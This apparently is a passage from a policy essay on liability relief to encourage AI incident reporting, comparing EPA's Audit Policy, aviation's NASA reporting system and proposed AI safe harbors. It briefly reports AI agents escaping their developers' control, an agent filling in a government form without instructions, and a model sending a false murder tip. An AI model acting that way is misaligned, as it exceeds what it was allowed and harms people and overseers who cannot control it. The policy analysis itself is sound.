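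The reasoning resembles a rule that many American courts apply to prescription drugs. A manufacturer can generally meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, because the doctor knows the patient and decides on the treatment. The bill would extend this approach to AI, where it is weaker because a doctor can look up a drug's known side effects but may have no practical way to predict when a model will invent an answer. Publication helps only if the documents describe failures in terms that a professional can act on.

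Certification addresses a different uncertainty, about what counts as reasonable care. In negligence cases, courts decide whether a company took reasonable care only after someone has suffered harm. A frontier developer deciding how many evaluations are enough has very few rulings to guide it. Lawsuits may also end before they produce one. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. A federal judge allowed much of the case to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what care the company should have taken.

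A certifying body could write a standard before harm occurs and revise it as models change. Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough, and he has similar doubts about relying on tort law during the transition to advanced AI. His argument is stronger for safeguards that experts already know how to test than for dangers that nobody can yet measure. Certification under a poor standard would give a developer legal certainty without making anyone safer.

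The third argument is that legal protection would encourage candor. Kolt and colleagues proposed safe harbors partly because a developer may withhold information that a plaintiff could use against it. This argument is the most relevant to incident reports, but the four proposals barely address it. They protect developers that publish documents or pass inspections, whether or not those developers report what later goes wrong. Critics reply that immunity may make developers less careful.

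### The White House meeting of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force discussed relief for companies that report. Accounts differ on which companies it had in mind.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) relied on a statement from an administration spokesperson and described two separate discussions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the reporting system, gave an update on national standards for how AI developers report incidents and share cybersecurity information. The members also considered how to get critical infrastructure providers, such as those in banking, energy and emergency services, to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Reuters reported no legal relief for AI developers and no time limit.

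A task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, urged federal agencies to apply their rules flexibly, for 12 months or longer, to any company that chose to tell them in good faith about a security flaw or a cyber incident, according to a summary of the institute's newsletter in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The summary presents the recommendation as relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks and does not give its date. The task force also wanted clearer, less duplicative reporting requirements and more protection for infrastructure operators from punitive action.

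Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website, also gives 12 months but says that the relief was for AI companies. It is the weakest of the three accounts because it does not name its source and dates the meeting to November 14, a Saturday, while also calling it "the Thursday meeting".

The task force therefore probably recommended about a year of leniency, mainly for companies that suffer attacks. There is little evidence that the relief was for AI developers, though a developer could still benefit if someone attacked its own systems. But after the Hugging Face intrusion, relief for victims would have encouraged Hugging Face to report without changing OpenAI's position.

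The justification that Newsroom America gives also fits victims of attacks better than it fits AI developers. The task force argued that existing cybersecurity standards may be out of date because AI is making attacks more dangerous. A bank could follow every rule and still suffer a breach, and fining it might only discourage other banks from reporting theirs. A developer that failed to contain its own agent has a weaker case for the same leniency.

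If agencies extended the policy to developers, they would have to decide when a report counts as voluntary. Reuters noted that AI companies had disclosed some escapes by their agents only after independent researchers discovered them. Granting relief for a report made after such a discovery would reward a company for telling the government what it was about to learn anyway. October's instruction that companies "must" disclose incidents adds another difficulty, because a report the government has already ordered would be hard to call voluntary.

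### What a federal agency can waive

Even a generous policy from federal agencies would be a form of penalty relief. An agency can usually decide not to seek a fine for a violation. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review such a decision. They can review it if Congress has limited the agency's discretion, for instance by ordering it to act in certain cases.

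The agency's promise does not bind anyone else who could act on the same incident.

| Who could act against the developer | Can a federal agency's promise prevent it? | What could |
|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | Usually, while the policy lasts | The agency's own policy |
| Another federal agency or a federal prosecutor | No, unless it joins the policy | A joint policy, or an act of Congress |
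| A state attorney general | No | The state's own decision, or an act of Congress |
| People or businesses that suffered harm | No | A state or federal law granting civil immunity |
| The European Commission | No | The Commission's own decision, or a change in EU law |

A single agency may control only a small part of the legal risk of disclosure. Suppose an AI agent steals a hospital's patient records and the hospital reports the theft to the Department of Health and Human Services. The department could decline to seek a penalty under HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy. But Congress has also authorized state attorneys general to sue over HIPAA violations, and patients may have claims under state law. The hospital's lawyers would have to consider all of these risks before advising it to send a candid report.

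For an AI developer, a federal waiver might cover even less. Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. In the hypothetical case, where the fine was California's maximum, a federal waiver would remove neither the fine nor the added lawsuit costs. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept reporting under a comparable federal rule in place of the state's own. That would spare a developer from filing twice but would not protect it from lawsuits by people it had harmed.

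It is also unclear which federal penalties an agency would waive. No general federal statute requires AI developers to report safety incidents, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. Newsroom America mentions reports that the government planned to publish, by the end of November, an overview of the laws that apply to American AI developers. That overview would at least help a developer's lawyers judge how much protection a promise of leniency would give.

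Twelve months is short for this purpose because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. Suppose a company reports a violation in March 2027 and the policy expires that November. A later administration could still seek a penalty in 2030 unless the agency has promised permanent relief for reports it receives during the year. Courts seldom hold the federal government to an official's informal assurance, so a cautious company would want written terms saying that reports made before the policy expires stay protected afterward.

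Leniency does not keep the report out of court either. An agency may be able to withhold confidential business information from the public, but a plaintiff who sues the developer can request the developer's copy. A statute could bar the authorities or private plaintiffs from relying on the report itself, but engineers' memories and the original logs would normally remain available as evidence because they exist whether or not the company reports.

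States can offer leniency under their own laws. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies 60 days to fix a violation before the state attorney general can sue. A company also has a defense if it discovers the violation through its own testing, including attempts to make its system misbehave. This gives companies a reason to look for problems, but the act prohibits only a short list of practices, such as deliberately building a system to encourage self-harm, and does not require a company to publish its test results.

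Congress can go further than any agency or state because federal law can override state law. The RISE Act would override state law for the claims it covers. Senators have also proposed limiting both liability and state enforcement against major technology companies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center opposes these limits in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*. A statute could instead protect only a developer that reported an incident within a few days and preserved the evidence. That protection could cover an incident such as the false murder tip, which none of the four proposals could cover.

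## Did pollution programs get companies to report their own violations?

Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines under its Audit Policy for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. The policy is a precedent for the penalty relief that a federal agency could offer AI developers. People often discuss the policy together with two other EPA programs that work quite differently.

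| Program | What it asks of a company | Is it compulsory? | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yearly figures, for publication, on its releases of listed chemicals | Yes, above certain thresholds | Nothing, though it risks a fine if it doesn't file |
| 33/50 program (1991–95) | A pledge to cut releases of 17 chemicals | No | Public recognition |
| Audit Policy | Disclosure and correction of a violation it found itself | No | A waiver of all or most of the punitive part of the fine |

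### Compulsory figures

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A facility must report if it has at least ten employees, operates in a targeted industry and makes or uses more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. The thresholds range from 10 to 25,000 pounds, according to *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008).

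EPA released the first figures in June 1989. James Hamilton studied 436 publicly traded companies that appeared in them and found that the average company lost $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their emissions by more than others in their industries, which suggests that embarrassment in front of investors changed what some managers did. Homebuyers seem to have reacted less. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) cites a study by Bui and Mayer which found that publishing the data had little effect on house prices.

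The figures come from the companies, and the law lets them estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the air. They also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many kinds of natural data, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which is a warning sign but doesn't prove that anyone lied.

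An inventory of AI incidents could rely on the same pressure, and because every developer would have to file, none would suffer for being the only one to do so. But AI incidents would be harder to compare than chemical releases. A pound of benzene is the same at every plant, whereas developers run different tests under different conditions and have no common unit for measuring an agent's misbehavior. Regulators also have no equivalent of an air monitor for checking what a model does inside the company.

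### A voluntary pledge

The 33/50 program was named for its goals of cutting releases of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and releases had fallen by half by 1994, a year early.

The voluntary program may have caused only part of these reductions, because EPA measured them from 1988 but did not invite companies to join until 1991. Suppose a company released 100 tons in 1988 and was already cutting 9 tons a year for its own reasons. It would be down to 73 tons by 1991 and 46 tons by 1994. EPA could then count it as having met the 50% goal early, although the pledge had changed nothing. An international treaty on the ozone layer was also forcing companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals.

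Economists have tried to separate the effect of the pledge from these trends. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon studied the chemical industry and reported in 1999 that the program had significantly reduced releases between 1991 and 1993. In 2007 Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna followed participating companies to the end of the program and concluded that an earlier trend explained much of the fall. The program may still have helped in the chemical industry during its first years, but the 2007 study makes it hard to credit the pledge with the headline reduction. Companies that joined could expect some good publicity, but Vidovic and Khanna (2011) pointed out in a study of individual facilities that a facility had no specific incentive to take part.

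Neither the Inventory nor the pledge asked a company to admit breaking the law. The Audit Policy does.

### How the Audit Policy works

In the early 1990s several companies examined their own operations, found that practices they had thought harmless were breaking pollution limits, and told the authorities. The best known was Coors, the Colorado brewer. Regulators might never have found these violations on their own, but they still fined the companies, so other companies could conclude that it was safer not to look for violations.

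EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995) was the agency's answer, and EPA revised it in 2000. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, sets out nine conditions that a company must meet for the fullest relief:

1. It found the violation through an environmental audit or a regular program of self-evaluation.
2. No law, permit or settlement required the check that found it.
3. It disclosed the violation within 21 days of discovery.
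4. It did so before the authorities announced an inspection or investigation, and before anyone gave notice of a lawsuit.
5. It corrected the violation within 60 days of discovery, unless technical problems made that impossible, and repaired any harm.
6. It identified the cause and took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that facility in the past three years, or at the parent company's other facilities in the past five.
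8. The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and did not breach an order, consent agreement or plea agreement.
9. It cooperated with EPA and supplied the documents the agency asked for.

A company that discovers a violation on March 1 therefore has until March 22 to report it and until April 30 to fix it.

An EPA fine has two parts. The punitive part, which the agency calls the gravity component, reflects how serious the violation was. The rest recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by not installing a filter. EPA waives the whole punitive part if the company meets all nine conditions, and 75% of it if the company meets every condition except the first, but it still recovers the gain. If the punitive part were $400,000 and the gain $100,000, a company would pay $500,000 if EPA caught it, $200,000 if it reported a violation it had found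 by chance, and $100,000 if it reported one that its audit program had found.

Keeping that last $100,000 prevents a company from breaking a rule on purpose, confessing and coming out ahead. The policy also says that EPA will not recommend criminal prosecution of companies that act in good faith, as long as the violation did no actual harm, and that it will not routinely request audit reports. But these are guidelines for the agency's staff, and Pfaff and Sanchirico note critics' complaint that the policy contains no enforceable promise to a company that comes forward.

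### Small violations

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and EPA presented this as proof that the policy worked. To examine what companies had disclosed, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 completed self-disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 ordinary EPA enforcement cases.

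Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations companies disclosed, but only 17% of those in ordinary cases. The table shows the average fine per violation under three of the laws involved. For disclosed violations, the figure is the fine EPA proposed before any reduction.

| | Disclosed by companies | EPA administrative cases | EPA court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share under the right-to-know law that created the Inventory | 72.2% | 10.6% | 1.6% |
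| Share under the Clean Water Act | 6.6% | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| Share under the Clean Air Act | 0.2% | 11.1% | 20.7% |
| Average fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

A few huge cases account for much of the disclosed total. The telephone company GTE alone reported 511 failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. But disclosures still skew toward paperwork violations when Pfaff and Sanchirico count only the first violation in each case. For most of the laws they could compare, disclosed violations drew smaller fines than ordinary ones under the same law. A missing report can matter, since firefighters need to know what a burning building contains, but the fines suggest that EPA considered most of these violations minor.

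The way EPA divides a fine may explain part of the tilt. Suppose the total fine is *F*, the punitive share of it is *x*, and the company sees a probability *p* that EPA will find the violation anyway. Silence costs it *p* × *F* on average. If it reports and receives the full waiver, it pays (1 − *x*) × *F*. Leaving lawsuits aside, it will report if

*x* > 1 − *p*

Whether a company saves money by reporting depends on its chance of getting caught and on how much of the total fine is its gain from the violation, not on the size of the fine. For GTE, the punitive part was $2.38 million and the gain from not filing was only $52,264, so the company came out ahead by reporting if it saw more than about a 2% chance of getting caught. A factory that had saved $600,000 on pollution equipment and faced a total fine of $1 million would come out ahead only if it saw more than a 60% chance. Because paperwork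 is cheap to do, a company gains little by neglecting it, and EPA can forgive nearly the whole fine.

Pfaff and Sanchirico had this breakdown for only eight cases, so they could not test the explanation properly. They also suggest that a missing form may be cheaper to find than a leak, or that companies may hand over minor violations as a "red herring", hoping the regulator will look no further. Lawsuits could matter too, because a late form, once filed, can seldom support a private suit, while illegal emissions may have injured somebody who can sue. This last explanation fits the hypothetical AI incident discussed earlier, in which penalty relief offset only 0.5% of the added exposure to lawsuits.

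Their unusual proposal is that EPA could reduce the fine whenever a company's own audit had made it easier for the agency to detect a violation, even if the company had never reported it. Companies would then lose nothing by investigating thoroughly and keeping good records. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer that monitored its agents and kept the logs. It would encourage the searches that any later report depends on, but it would not by itself get the results to the government any sooner.

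### Inspections come first

*Coerced Confessions*, a 2008 study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the Audit Policy if they had recently undergone inspections or other enforcement. Facilities with immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed were also more likely to report.

Stafford found a similar pattern among about 631,000 facilities that handle hazardous waste. Only 325 of them, or about 5 in 10,000, disclosed a violation of any environmental law in 2001. Regulators inspected 3% of the facilities that year and found violations at roughly a third of those, so many more facilities had violations than disclosed them. Facilities that regulators had inspected more often in the previous five years were more likely to disclose violations.

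Unlike other research, Stretesky's *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (2006) found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. Its other findings matched: large companies used the policy more, and they mostly disclosed violations of reporting rules. The study compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that had not used it but that regulators had found in violation during the same period. This choice of comparison group may explain the different result on inspections. Regulators probably watch companies they have already caught more closely than most, which would make it hard to see any effect of inspections on the companies that used the policy.

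The other two studies compared disclosers with a wider range of facilities. Their result is what the theory of self-reporting predicts, since a lighter fine is worth little to a company that expects no fine. None of the three studies was an experiment, and regulators tend to inspect facilities where they expect trouble, which also have more to report. Even so, Short and Toffel's finding that reports followed recent enforcement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

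### After a company reports

A company that reports its own violations may hope that inspectors will leave it alone. EPA has never promised that, and its staff disagree about what a self-report suggests about a company. Toffel and Short spoke to one inspector who would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself and another who would be more suspicious, reasoning that a facility with one mistake probably has others.

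In practice, facilities that disclosed violations were inspected less. Stafford estimated that a typical hazardous waste facility had a 1.87% chance of inspection in 2002, but only a 0.04% chance if it had disclosed a violation the year before. For a typical facility with a poor record, the estimate fell from about 15% to less than 0.1%. So few facilities disclosed that the exact figures are unreliable, but the drop worried Stafford because a company could report something trivial and use the "enforcement holiday" that followed to commit a more serious violation. She thought the danger was limited because so few facilities took part and regulators were already ignoring most of the rest.

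Toffel and Short tested whether the companies deserved the leniency. They matched each facility that disclosed a violation with others in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The resulting sample of almost 20,000 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act included 688 that had disclosed violations. They then counted abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, which routine auditing ought to prevent.

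Abnormal releases fell by 20% and inspections by 17% at facilities that had disclosed, compared with their matches. Both declines came from facilities with clean records, where releases and inspections each fell by 23%. Neither fell significantly at facilities with recent violations, so regulators seem to have told the two groups apart. This conflicts with Stafford's finding that facilities with poor records gained the most, but she studied a different program and looked only one year ahead. Toffel and Short's smaller estimates are more credible because they matched facilities more closely.

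The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), likewise found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Matching cannot rule out that something else, such as a new plant manager, led to both the disclosure and the improvement. The counts of abnormal releases also depend on what the facilities chose to report, because they come from the Toxics Release Inventory.

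Short later found that companies that promised to police themselves complied better under certain conditions, and that monitoring by regulators was more effective than warnings, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*.

### State privilege and immunity laws

Many states thought EPA's offer too modest and passed laws of their own, beginning with Oregon in 1993. Some laws created an audit privilege, which keeps the documents from a company's environmental audit out of court. It resembles a use restriction but also binds private plaintiffs. Some granted audit immunity, which protects a company from civil penalties for violations it discloses, so it is penalty relief rather than civil immunity. By August 2001 EPA listed 26 states with one or both kinds of law, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico. The agency called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to revoke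 the authority to enforce federal rules from states that adopted them.

Stafford compared hazardous waste facilities in states with and without these laws. Immunity roughly doubled a typical facility's chance of disclosing a violation, though only from about 2 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. Privilege had no detectable effect. She suggests that privilege makes audits less risky but gives companies no direct reason to disclose the results. Her data covered disclosures to EPA, so she couldn't tell whether privilege led companies to do more audits and fix violations without reporting them.

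The immunity result is weaker for large companies. When Stafford repeated the analysis for about 35,000 large producers of hazardous waste, the estimated effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Frontier developers' legal departments are more like those of large producers than of small workshops, so her main estimate may overstate the effect of a similar law on AI developers.

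### The policy today

JD Supra's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* explains that the 2000 version of the policy still applies, with guidance that EPA updated in 2021. Since 2015, companies have filed most disclosures through an online system that resolves many right-to-know violations automatically. This reduces the time EPA staff spend on minor disclosures and leaves them more time for serious cases.

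EPA has also tried to attract reports of more serious violations. The yearly totals peaked in 2005 and then fell, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists, and the agency acknowledged that many of the violations were minor paperwork problems. In August 2008 it offered special terms to companies that had recently bought a facility. A new owner can blame the old one for violations, and EPA does not make it pay back the money the previous owner saved by not complying.

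Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA guidance quoted in EHS Daily Advisor's *A Look at EPA's Audit Policy and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. That is about 1,100 a year, out of more than a million facilities that EPA regulates. In fiscal year 2025, the agency received 538 disclosures or new-owner agreements covering 957 facilities (EPA, 2026).

The Trump administration favors this approach. *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* (D'Angelo and Green, 2025) describes a shift from adversarial enforcement toward cooperation and voluntary disclosure. In December 2025 the EPA told its staff to "prioritize ensuring compliance" when handling possible violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*.

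Sources disagree about whether the enforcement threat behind the policy has weakened. EPA concluded 2,127 civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, its highest total in nine years. But EDGI's *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*, an annotated critique by a group that monitors environmental data, objects that the agency now handles almost all cases itself and rarely takes polluters to court. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, calculated that EPA's administrative penalties came to $40.9 million between Inauguration Day and the end of September 2025, compared with an inflation-adjusted $48.7 million in the same months of 2021. If inspections do drive self-reporting, weaker enforcement should eventually reduce disclosures, however generous the relief, but one year's total can't settle that.

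### The same terms for an AI developer

Some of the Audit Policy's terms would suit AI well. Anthropic told the police about its model's false murder tip nine days after discovering it, within the policy's 21-day limit. The 72 days before the discovery would not have counted against the company, but the policy gives companies a reason to shorten such delays, because only violations found through systematic checks qualify for the full waiver. If a developer faced a $1 million fine and had gained nothing from the violation, finding it through systematic monitoring would save an extra $250,000, which might not pay for much searching of old logs.

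Other terms would deny relief for most of the incidents a regulator wants to hear about. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's SB 53 involve death, injury or enormous damage, and EPA gives no relief for violations that cause serious harm. The condition on repeat violations would be harsher still. It has little effect on a chemical company when one of its fifty plants has a new kind of problem, but a frontier developer runs similar agents on similar systems all year, so its incidents are more likely to count as repeats. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October 2026. If a regulator treated them as closely related violations, the company could have claimed relief only for the first.

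Regulators would also struggle to recover what a developer gained from a violation. A developer that skips safety checks might release a model weeks earlier and earn far more from the head start than California's maximum fine of $1 million. The fine could recover only a small part of that profit, and a developer that confessed and received a full waiver could keep it.

The Audit Policy also depends on companies being able to tell when they have broken a rule. A compliance officer who finds that nobody filed a form knows what the violation is and how to correct it, and companies mostly reported violations of this kind. An engineer who finds that an AI agent filled in a form on a government website without instructions may not be able to name any rule it broke, in which case there would be no penalty to waive. A legislature could create a clear duty, such as filing a monthly log of control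 incidents. Companies would then probably report late and incomplete logs, much as they reported missing chemical forms. A late log could still be useful if it included an incident that nobody outside the company knew about.

There are also far fewer AI developers than polluting facilities. Relaxing enforcement for a few hundred of several hundred thousand facilities makes little difference, but a regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of one frontier developer would be neglecting a large part of the industry. It would also struggle to learn whether the policy worked. Toffel and Short needed to compare thousands of similar facilities, and an AI regulator would have perhaps a dozen companies, no two of them closely matched.

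The largest difference is in inspection. Even the lightly policed hazardous waste facilities in Stafford's study had about a 3% chance of being inspected each year by someone with the legal power to do so. No American agency routinely inspects frontier developers. The October 2026 statement from the Super Intelligence Force warned them against delayed notification but did not set up inspections. Two of the three studies of who used the Audit Policy found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had inspected them in recent years.

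## Why do pilots report their own mistakes?

EPA's Audit Policy mostly brought in late forms, but American aviation gets people to report hazards, including their own errors. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send more than 10,000 reports in a typical month to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviewed reporting in nine industries and called ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary systems that a regulator does not manage.

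### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through clouds. Its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

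That crew flew for United Airlines and reported the trap to the company, which warned its other pilots. According to an earlier newsletter from NASA, the FAA heard about it too, but there was no accepted way to get the warning to other airlines quickly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found it "most unfortunate" that the close call had not led to open reporting and an investigation. US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* reproduces the passage and also says that the Air Force and TWA itself had told the FAA that pilots might take the phrase "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend. The FAA therefore had both a general warning and a specific one, so better reporting would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

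### From the FAA to NASA

The FAA started a confidential reporting program in May 1975 and promised not to punish those who used it. Most aviation organizations opposed the program. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, in which they believed the agency had manipulated or omitted the data they supplied. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that its role as enforcer would discourage people from reporting, and asked NASA to take over.

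ASRS opened on April 15, 1976. NASA could not fine a pilot or suspend a license, and the FAA agreed to keep the names of airlines and the models of aircraft out of the database. Pilots' and controllers' organizations then recommended the system to their members. Reports rose about tenfold. NASA received 1,464 reports in the first three months and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards, according to a summary by Billings, the project's manager. It received replies about 108 of the alerts, and in 70 of those cases somebody was taking action.

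Immunity alone cannot explain the jump in reporting, because the FAA's own program had also waived punishment. Eisenbraun and the aviation groups he quotes give immunity much of the credit, but the largest change was in who received the reports. The endorsements must have helped as well.

### How the protection works

The paper form has a detachable strip with the reporter's name and address. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clear up a detail. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. It removes all identifying details from the report, destroys the original, and adds some of the anonymous versions to a public database. Eisenbraun notes that by 1980 NASA had handled more than 17,000 reports without a breach of confidentiality.

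A use restriction backs this up. Under a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA may not use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action. It may still act on other evidence, such as radar data or a controller's account. That is when the strip becomes valuable, because the FAA will waive the penalty if the pilot can show all of the following:

- the violation was inadvertent;
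- it did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that reveals a lack of qualification or competence;
- no FAA enforcement action had found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude on June 1 and a controller reports her. If she writes to NASA by June 11 and meets the other conditions, the FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her license. If it does record a violation, she cannot get the same protection again for five years.

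The reporting system does not protect pilots who report accidents or crimes. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the reporter's name attached.

None of this gives immunity from civil suits. The "civil penalty" that the FAA waives is a fine owed to the government. A passenger who sprains a wrist when a pilot swerves can still sue, because neither the regulation nor the waiver binds that passenger. Pilots worry more about losing their licenses than about these suits, because the airline usually pays for its employees' negligence.

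### The fight over immunity

The original terms were more generous, since one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who had not filed it. In March 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond proposed to end the waiver while keeping reports anonymous. He told Congress that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He also complained that an airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

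An enforcer would see that as an abuse, but it was close to ideal for anyone trying to collect near misses. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the lost cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. A sample of the FAA's inquiries in 1978 supported him, since fewer than 6% matched a report. Bond's other argument was harder to dismiss. His regional directors unanimously said they had learned nothing significant from ASRS.

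The two sides compromised. Since 1979 the waiver has covered only the person who files the report. That person must prove they filed it, and an earlier violation can disqualify them. Under the same compromise, the use restriction became part of the regulations.

### What happened when the rules changed

An older FAA program comes closer to a test of immunity. From January 1968 the agency promised not to punish anyone involved in a reported near midair collision. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) says the agency had concluded that fear of enforcement was keeping many incidents hidden, and it calls reporting under the new policy successful. The agency's study of 1968 counted 2,230 reports and judged about half of them hazardous. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the promise through 1971, and then the agency let it lapse.

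Eisenbraun writes that reports then fell "dramatically", until there were too few to be useful, but he gives no figures. He says the immunity lasted about a year, but the FAA's circulars show that it lasted four. A later count does suggest a large drop. The table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* lists 568 reports for 1980, about a quarter of the 1968 total.

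Those figures are twelve years apart, and much else changed in that time. The FAA tightened control of the airspace around busy airports, and by 1980 pilots could report to NASA instead of the FAA. On the day immunity expired at the end of 1971, the FAA also canceled its reporting form and asked pilots to report by radio or telephone (FAA, *Near Midair Collision Reporting*, 1972). Some pilots may have stopped reporting because they feared punishment, and others because the form was gone.

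Danish air traffic controllers could once be punished for the errors they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports. In 2001 parliament passed a law that made reports confidential and protected those who filed promptly, except in cases such as gross negligence or substance abuse. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received about 15 reports in the year before its new system began and about 980 in the first year afterward.

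A change that large and sudden is unlikely to be a coincidence, but immunity was only part of the reason. The law also made failing to report an offense, and Naviair campaigned for the system among its controllers. The system also collected a wider range of events than before, so many of the 980 would not have been counted earlier. The Danish figures show what confidentiality, immunity and a legal duty can achieve together, but they are not evidence of what a purely voluntary system would have achieved.

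The American compromise of 1979, which narrowed pilots' immunity, provides evidence to the contrary. Defenders of the old terms feared that the change would discourage reporting. NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year at the time, and in 2014 it received 90,100. Part of the growth is artificial. Once a colleague's report no longer protected the rest of the crew, each member had a reason to file separately, as Eisenbraun predicted. Online forms also made filing easier, and some company programs now send their reports to NASA electronically. Still, a limited waiver from an agency that pilots trusted was evidently enough to keep them reporting.

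### What a rising count can prove

NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. In 2025 it received an average of about 11,000 a month, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. It received 8,846 in February 2026, about 69% of them from pilots. By April 2026 the total since 1976 had passed 2.3 million.

Reports fell in 2020 because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, not because pilots had become more careful. The number of reports depends on how many events occur and what share of them people report. If people report a tenth of 10,000 events, the count is 1,000. If the number of events then halves and people report four in ten, the count doubles to 2,000 even though flying has become safer.

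Either a rise or a fall in reports can therefore look like good news. NASA saw a rise in 2023 as a good sign, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting program for business aviation, saw "encouraging signs" in a fall. The foundation said it would also watch for "Reporting Fatigue", and AIN reports that the foundation had earlier warned that a dip might just mean fewer employees were taking part.

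An agency judged by such a count may also be tempted to mishandle it. After most American air traffic controllers lost their jobs in the strike of 1981, the FAA often cited falling numbers of near midair collisions as evidence that flying was still safe. According to Moore's *Aviation Safety* (1987), a consumer group obtained the field reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that had never reached the database. The agency then raised its total for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its total for 1984 from 299 to 589. Near collisions had been rising since the strike. They also did not rise and fall with actual collisions. In 1985 pilots reported 758 near collisions, but the 24 midair collisions that year were the second-lowest total in 20 years.

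A single report can prove that a hazard exists. In the 1970s, controllers cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night to descend to 3,500 feet. After asking at least three times, he learned that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of its kind to reach NASA. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures without needing to know how often this happened.

### Reporting through the employer

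Since 1997 the FAA has also run the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report through their own company. A committee with one member each from the company, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report and has to agree on what to do about it. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no punitive action and the company agrees not to discipline the employee for what the report reveals. The program does not cover crimes, intentional falsification, substance abuse or deliberate disregard for safety.

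Many of these reports describe events the FAA would not otherwise know about. In the first half of 2026, the Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026) received 760 ASAP reports about 432 events. It classed 703 of the reports (92%) as sole-source, meaning the FAA had no other evidence of the event.

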